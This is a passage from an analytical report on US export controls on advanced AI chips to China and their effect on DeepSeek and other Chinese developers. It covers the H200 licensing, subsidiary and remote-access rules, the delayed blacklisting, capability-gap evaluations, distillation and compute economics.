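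In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change formal on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but the Bureau now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming denial. The policy covers chips with a processing score (speed multiplied by the number of bits) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

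The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

A GB200 scores about 40,000, far above the limit, while the H20 scores about 2,400. In nine months, the United States went from blocking the H20 to considering licences for a chip with more than six times its score.

The new policy comes with several conditions:

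- The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or use up factory capacity needed for them.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s at home, it could send at most 500,000.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm what the chips can do.
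- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must give the Bureau a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The Bureau justified the change by citing the security benefits of American leadership in AI and did not present it as a response to DeepSeek. It expected only about 100 more licence applications a year. A licence does not guarantee a sale, since according to Becher the Chinese government was warning companies not to buy American chips.

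Under the policy, Chinese companies' foreign branches face stricter rules than their headquarters. The Bureau considers an application for H200s on its merits if the chips are for a Chinese company in Shanghai, but still presumes denial if they are for the company's subsidiary in Singapore. The change does not legalise earlier shipments, so if DeepSeek imported H100s without a licence in 2024, that remains a breach.

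### The dispute over foreign subsidiaries

The confusion over subsidiaries began with a rule that the government never enforced. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have created licence requirements for advanced chips worldwide. The Bureau moved the existing licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers into this framework. Four months later, under Trump, it announced that it would not enforce the framework and instructed its enforcement officials accordingly.

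Exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement had also ended. Stanciuc writes that some officials feared Chinese companies such as Alibaba had used the gap to buy Blackwell servers legally through foreign subsidiaries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that other officials denied there had been a gap.

On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it was still enforcing the requirement of November 2023. Its decision to ignore the framework applied only to chips for buyers without a Chinese headquarters or parent. In June, the Bureau added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance covers servers containing the chips as well as the chips themselves.

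Lawyers quoted in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) also saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction, though Beijing criticised it. The Bureau has the better formal argument, because the requirement predates the framework. But a seller who relied on the May 2025 announcement would have a fair defence, or at least grounds for leniency.

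Under the 2023 version of the rule, a seller broke it only if it had "knowledge" of the buyer's Chinese parent. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, the requirement is now among the strict liability rules, so a seller can be liable without knowing who owned the buyer.

The Bureau was more lenient with companies that already had the chips. It wrote that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators who otherwise follow the regulations do not have to stop using them. Hogan Lovells takes this to mean that continued use would not trigger General Prohibition Ten.

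This could matter for V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, near the end of the disputed year. If a DeepSeek subsidiary bought Blackwells abroad during that year, the Bureau would say that the seller had needed a licence, and the seller could say that the government had led it to think it didn't. There is no public evidence of such a purchase.

### The limits on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed most of the remaining legal route in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the sender knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The same applies if a data centre that already has the chips later starts serving such customers on that scale. The Bureau will decide applications case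 by case. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

A volume is significant if the chips' processing scores add up to more than 12 million, either in one data centre or across several that work as one. That is about 760 H100s or 300 GB200s. The table applies the limit to DeepSeek's known or estimated training clusters, as if DeepSeek had rented them abroad.

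| Training | Chips | Combined score | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | 512 H800s | 8.1 million | 0.7 times |
| V3 | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 times |
| V4-Pro (DePue's estimate) | 2,000 to 2,500 GB200s | 80 to 100 million | 7 to 8 times |

So the rule would cover training a large model like V3 or V4-Pro, but not the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, which needed far fewer chips at once.

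The rule is mostly not retroactive. Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". If DeepSeek trained V4 on rented chips, it did so before the limit existed.

That leaves some doubt about whether earlier rentals were legal. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Bureau also made "contestable" assertions in the rule about data centres that had previously served Chinese companies. The 2009 and 2014 opinions are strong evidence that ordinary renting was legal. A data centre built for a single Chinese company would be easier to challenge, because the 2023 requirement covers chips sent "for" a Chinese company as well as to one.

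The Bureau also added a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Suspicions about DeepSeek had involved Singapore and Malaysia since January 2025, but many other cases had involved them too.

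DeepSeek was probably not the immediate cause of the rule, which appeared only days after Unemployment Labs published its study of V4's weights. That is too soon for the study to have prompted such a long legal text. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes the rule as overdue and says it could help the department against its critics. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. The Information has reported that his long-standing ties to Alice Huang enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Singapore's police are investigating her and the cloud company Megaspeed.

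The department's own press release shows how much the White House was involved. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

### The decision not to blacklist DeepSeek

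The US government has not carried out its one decision specifically about DeepSeek. In June 2026 Reuters reported that a committee of several US departments had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. Stan (2026) explains in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the committee's approval normally comes just before a listing. The Trump administration held off, however, because it did not want to increase tensions with Beijing.

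*美國暫緩將DeepSeek及百餘家公司列入貿易黑名單* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, relays more of the Reuters report. The committee includes officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments and sometimes the Treasury, but Commerce has to publish the listing. Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau, had tried to avoid listing Chinese companies since late 2025. At least 75 of the companies waiting to be listed worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Philip Luck of CSIS noted that the government had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest pause in more than a decade.

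China's foreign ministry responded by accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) also called the delay, if the report was true, a good sign for relations between the two countries.

A listing would not have shown that DeepSeek smuggled chips, because the committee needs only reasonable grounds to think that a company acts against US security or foreign-policy interests. That standard is much lower than proof of a crime, and the allegations about DeepSeek's military ties could meet it without any finding about H100s. The delay does not clear DeepSeek either, since the reported reason was diplomatic.

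A listing would also have less practical effect than the word "blacklist" implies. DeepSeek already needs a licence for H100s and Blackwells. A listing would extend that requirement to other American goods, software and technology, and would probably end DeepSeek's chances of getting H200s under the January 2026 policy. It would not stop people from downloading DeepSeek's models.

By early December 2026, the United States had apparently still not blacklisted DeepSeek. It had blacklisted Megaspeed in November, but that carried less risk of a quarrel with Beijing because Megaspeed has its headquarters in Singapore.

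## Whether chip controls slowed DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

The export controls may have stopped Chinese companies from building models close to the best American ones, merely slowed them down, or had no effect. People often confuse these claims. V3 and R1 disproved the idea that the controls would keep China far behind, but a shortage of chips could still have delayed DeepSeek's models or limited how many people it could serve. Critics such as Jensen Huang went further and concluded that the policy had failed altogether.

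V3 is weak evidence on whether chip controls slowed Chinese developers, because the controls barely restricted the chips it was trained on. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until 14 months before V3 came out. V3 therefore shows what a Chinese developer could do under the weak 2022 rule. The stricter 2023 rule would matter only once DeepSeek needed more chips or newer ones.

Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done without the controls. A comparison of Chinese AI before and after they began would have hardly any "before" to use, because the first general rule came out in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and nine months before Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek.

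The capability gap does not measure the effect of the controls either, because Chinese companies might have been behind without them. Suppose the best Chinese model is eight months behind the best American one. If the gap would have been three months without the controls, then the controls slowed Chinese companies by five months. But the controls had no effect on the gap if those companies would have been eight months behind anyway, because they started later or had less money.

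### Signs that DeepSeek was short of chips

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said in a footnote to the announcement, translated by ChinaTalk, that a shortage of high-end computing limited how much V4-Pro usage it could handle. It expected to cut the price significantly once Huawei shipped its new Ascend 950 systems in volume later in the year. A company has little reason to tell paying customers that its service is short of capacity unless it is. But the footnote concerns serving users, where Heim and Huang had expected the controls to hurt first, and does not show that DeepSeek lacked chips for training.

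The evidence about training comes from unnamed insiders. The Chinese technology news site 36Kr, which ChinaTalk quotes, reported that DeepSeek had a "relatively serious" training failure in mid-2025, and that V4 was late partly because DeepSeek was moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. DeepSeek also put off work on generating images and other media, mainly because it was short of computing power and cash.

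ChinaTalk thought that DeepSeek's effort to prove Chinese chips could do the job had "probably" led to the failed run and delayed V4 by months, but 36Kr did not say that Huawei's chips had caused the failure. Staff also disagreed about the direction of training at the time, one insider said, and Liang made demands that they found hard to reconcile with the work. DeepSeek also lost important researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi.

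Even if the move to Huawei caused the delay, the export controls may be only indirectly responsible. ChinaTalk describes DeepSeek as a national champion under heavy political pressure to show that Chinese chips work, while other Chinese developers used smuggled chips or rented Nvidia chips abroad. DePue's later study suggests that DeepSeek also turned to Nvidia's newest chips. Beijing wanted self-reliance partly because of the controls, but it might have pushed companies towards Huawei even without them.

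The Huawei-led team's post-training of V4 on 1,000 Ascend chips suggests that Chinese hardware can do some of the training work. This is evidence against the chip controls having had a severe effect. It is less clear how much of the work Chinese hardware can do, because the team started from a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained. Post-training took only 0.2% of the GPU-hours for V3, although reinforcement learning has since made this stage much larger. LongCat-2.0, the Meituan model in which DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware, is better evidence that Chinese hardware can be used for training.

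China may have more trouble making enough AI chips than making them work. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk estimates that this equals about one week of American chip production, after adjusting for quality.

Chinese developers also spend far less on computing than American ones. According to Epoch AI's April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu) combined, and OpenAI spent even more than Anthropic. The comparison does not include DeepSeek.

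The controls cannot explain all of that difference, because Chinese companies have much less to spend. ChinaTalk estimates that investors from the Gulf states had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai could not have afforded as much computing as Anthropic even if Nvidia had been allowed to sell them any of its products. Money also partly limited DeepSeek, which took no outside investment until June 2026. Until November 2026, it could generally have rented more chips abroad without breaking US rules if it had had the money and found a willing provider.

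### How far behind the Chinese models are

DeepSeek said in its V4 report, as quoted by ChinaTalk, that the model was "3 to 6 months behind" the best in the world. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer gap when it tested V4-Pro in April. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

CAISI gave V4-Pro nine tests in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then combined the results with a method from educational testing, in which students who have answered different questions can still get marks on one scale. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between them. On CAISI's scale, where 200 points triple the odds, this comes to:

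chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 3^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 200))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. V4-Pro scored 800 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

The size of the gap varied greatly from test to test. These are six of the nine:

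| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
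| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4-Pro came close on the well-known public tests in the first three rows. It did much worse on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which only a few outsiders may have seen. Developers can tune a model for a public test, and the model's training text may include the questions.

This explains most of the difference between CAISI's figure and DeepSeek's. CAISI calculated that on the tests DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, V4-Pro looked about as good as American models released only two months earlier. DeepSeek therefore claimed less for V4 than its own results would have supported. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it did not pick them because V4-Pro did badly on them.

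CAISI's eight-month estimate depends partly on its decision to give the five fields equal weight. The hacking challenges and abstract puzzles, on which V4-Pro was weak, therefore count for about two-fifths of the result. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, and outsiders cannot repeat its private tests. But it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, so it probably did not set the model up badly. Eight months is probably the best single estimate for V4, and DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months is fairly close.

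Later press reports suggest a much smaller gap, but most measure it in test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the figure was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Such percentages depend heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, for example, V4-Pro scored 6% lower than GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 44% lower on PortBench.

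Hacking tests in July showed one of the largest gaps between Chinese and American models. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The scores come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. The tests included ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

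A gap in months can also mislead, because it depends on which American model is used for comparison. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported in December that Moonshot's latest model had matched an American one within 93 days. But the same model was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on another index, so the 93 days do not measure its lag behind the leading models.

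The gap between Chinese and American models does not seem to have changed dramatically since V3. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scored between the Claude models of June and October 2024, which put it two to six months behind Anthropic at release. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that Chinese models had not fallen far behind on that index and guessed, without much confidence, that the gap had stayed about the same. It also quoted a recent remark by Tang Jie of Z.ai that the gap may be "actually widening". CAISI found that the American lead was typically about eight months over the period it studied.

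All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. In November, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 on the company's internal index and its best public model scored 179.4, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The gap is about two months of progress at Anthropic's rate since June. Chinese companies may also have better unreleased models, but nobody has published comparable numbers for them.

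### Why the gap is smaller than the difference in computing

A tenfold difference in computing ought to produce a larger gap than eight months. Suppose a Chinese company knows the same methods as an American one but has a tenth of the computing. It can match the American model only once better methods have made such a model ten times cheaper to train. At the two rates of progress used earlier to judge V3's cost, fourfold and sixfold a year, that takes:

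log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.66 years, or 20 months

log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or 15 months

In eight months, costs fall only by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3. Chinese companies would have to make up the remaining factor of three or four in some other way. This is only a rough estimate of the gap, because it treats a difference in total spending as a difference in the computing used for each model.

Better methods that work on any amount of hardware are one possible explanation, but Sanderson and colleagues measured the 3.5-fold gain on a model with only about 50 million parameters. The gain fell to 1.8-fold on a model with 110 million parameters, and V3 uses over 300 times that many for each token.

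American developers can also use these methods. Those in the experiment include layer normalization, a 2016 method that keeps the numbers inside a model within a convenient range. A method that both sides have adopted makes training cheaper for both and doesn't change the gap between them. The experiment therefore does little to explain how China keeps up with a rival that has far more chips.

The most valuable methods also tend to need scale. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 20 to 50, while the methods that work at any scale each cut it by less than a factor of two. Two designs that the group classed as needing scale made its smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence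 explosion?* that many people have observed this pattern of gains that grow with training compute. A developer that can run only small experiments would benefit less from such methods and might not notice that they work.

Epoch AI considers whether developers with few chips might make up for the shortage by inventing better methods. Scarcity gives them a reason to take risks, and DeepSeek's attention method is an example of what they can invent. But the companies with the most computing power can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as DeepSeek's, even after allowing for living costs. Each side can also copy the other's methods, and DeepSeek's are especially easy to copy because it publishes them so openly.

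#### Learning from American models

Epoch AI thinks the most promising explanation is distillation, or training on a better model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Distillation does not take much data. Developers can distil R1 into a smaller model with about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

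It is hard to say how much computing distillation saves. Olmo 3, an open model, beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers made other improvements besides using distillation, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit. Distilled copies also perform worse than the original, especially when they are small. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

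From evidence like this, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold difference in computing power by a factor of several, but does not eliminate it. Reducing the difference by a factor of three or four would be enough to shorten the expected lag from 15 to 20 months to eight. Both estimates are too rough to prove that distillation explains the shorter lag, but its effect is about the right size.

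If distillation explains why the gap is small, the small gap does not show that chips are unimportant, because Chinese companies would be learning from models that took a great many chips to develop. Distillation could let them follow closely, but they would find it hard to take the lead that way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would too, because they would have weaker models to distil from.

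The claims about distillation are open to doubt because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of it, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much of its training data came from American models. Distillation is also not enough on its own, since reasoning models usually need large-scale reinforcement learning too. And it would help even a Chinese company with plenty of chips, so its use doesn't show where China would be without the controls.

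#### Kaplan on computing and progress

The American companies may also use less computing for each model than outsiders had assumed. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's models back to 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a paper on how American labs could slow themselves down. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in methods.

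DeepSeek needed about 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train V4-Pro. Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶ is ten times that, and many Claude models were well under it, so the difference per model may be a good deal less than tenfold. At the speed of V3's chips, 10²⁶ FLOP would take 81 million GPU-hours:

10²⁶ ÷ (343 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 81 million

The 20,000 Hopper-class chips that Liang reportedly told investors about could do that in five and a half months, though the work would occupy the whole company. A cluster of a million such chips, the scale at which Amodei expected the controls to matter, would need a little over three days.

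Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that Kaplan's figure is only about "most" of Anthropic's models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

Kaplan still called computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, 机器之心 reports, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. In his view, the total used for a single training run has become a poor guide to how capable the model is.

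Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the connection between research and computing explicit. Researchers think of improvements, but they need chips to find out which ones work. One model he uses, from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is:

speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, a company with the same staff as a competitor but a tenth of the research compute improves its methods about 35% as fast. The 35% is only an illustration, because the model's exponents are assumptions. At that rate, Chinese developers working alone would fall further behind every year. The gap has stayed roughly constant, which suggests that they learn a lot from American papers, researchers and models.

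Kaplan's data also show why a shortage of pre-training chips may matter less than it used to. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Kaplan uses this comparison to show how much reinforcement learning can add. Chips like the H20 handle much of reinforcement learning well, so export limits on arithmetic speed slow it less than they slow pre-training.

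Chip controls are unlikely to prevent a company like DeepSeek from training any particular model. They are more likely to slow it by limiting how many experiments it can run and how many users it can serve once the model is ready.

### What the use of Blackwell chips shows

Both critics and supporters of the controls can cite DePue's evidence that Chinese companies have used Blackwell chips. Critics can say it shows that companies can get around the controls, while supporters can reply that Chinese developers would not go to the trouble of getting banned chips if Huawei's chips or their old H800s were good enough.

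A substantial number of restricted chips reach China despite the controls. Unemployment Labs estimated the size of five clusters, one each for the two V4 models, Kimi K3, MiniMax's M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. The estimates total 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwell chips, which DePue values at more than half a billion dollars. Smugglers may have moved much more. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia alone.

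Smuggling on the scale of Stewart's figure would not necessarily give Chinese companies all the chips they want. It would replace less than half of the $8 billion in H20 sales that Nvidia expected to lose in a single quarter of 2025.

The timing also suggests some delay. Nvidia was selling Blackwells to other customers in early 2025, but the first Chinese models with the Blackwell pattern, the two V4s, came out in April 2026. MiniMax followed in June, Moonshot in July and Ant Group in October, and all three had released models that matched Hopper earlier that year. Developers everywhere need months to install new chips and train a model on them, so the controls account for only part of the wait. Still, the Chinese companies would probably have started sooner if they could simply have ordered Blackwells.

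DeepSeek's use of faster chips supports the case for the controls more strongly if the company went to great trouble to get them. Training V4-Pro on the H800s it used for V3 would have taken about 160 days instead of two to three months. If DeepSeek paid smugglers to save that time, it must have badly needed faster chips. If it rented them legally in Malaysia, the decision was an ordinary one, and the controls mostly moved the work abroad rather than reducing it.

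Even with Blackwell chips, Kimi K3 was far behind the American models in the hacking tests of July 2026, so the chips alone are not enough to catch up.

Other Chinese developers seem to manage without Blackwell chips. The newest Alibaba and Z.ai models that DePue could read still match older Hopper chips, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a worldwide ranking for programming agents in mid-2026. This is some evidence that some Chinese companies can obey the ban on Blackwells without being held back, and that older chips are enough to stay within months of the lead.

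The Hopper match is less informative than it looks, however. Alibaba and Z.ai may have used restricted Hopper chips, or kept improving an old base model on newer chips. DePue could examine only models with public weights. Alibaba has been moving towards closed releases, according to Epoch AI, and its best models may have started on other chips.

Z.ai may also be short of computing power to serve users, as DeepSeek was with V4-Pro. In April, a Chinese technology blogger translated by ChinaTalk wrote that GLM-5.1, the version before GLM-5.2, was an excellent model held back by this shortage.
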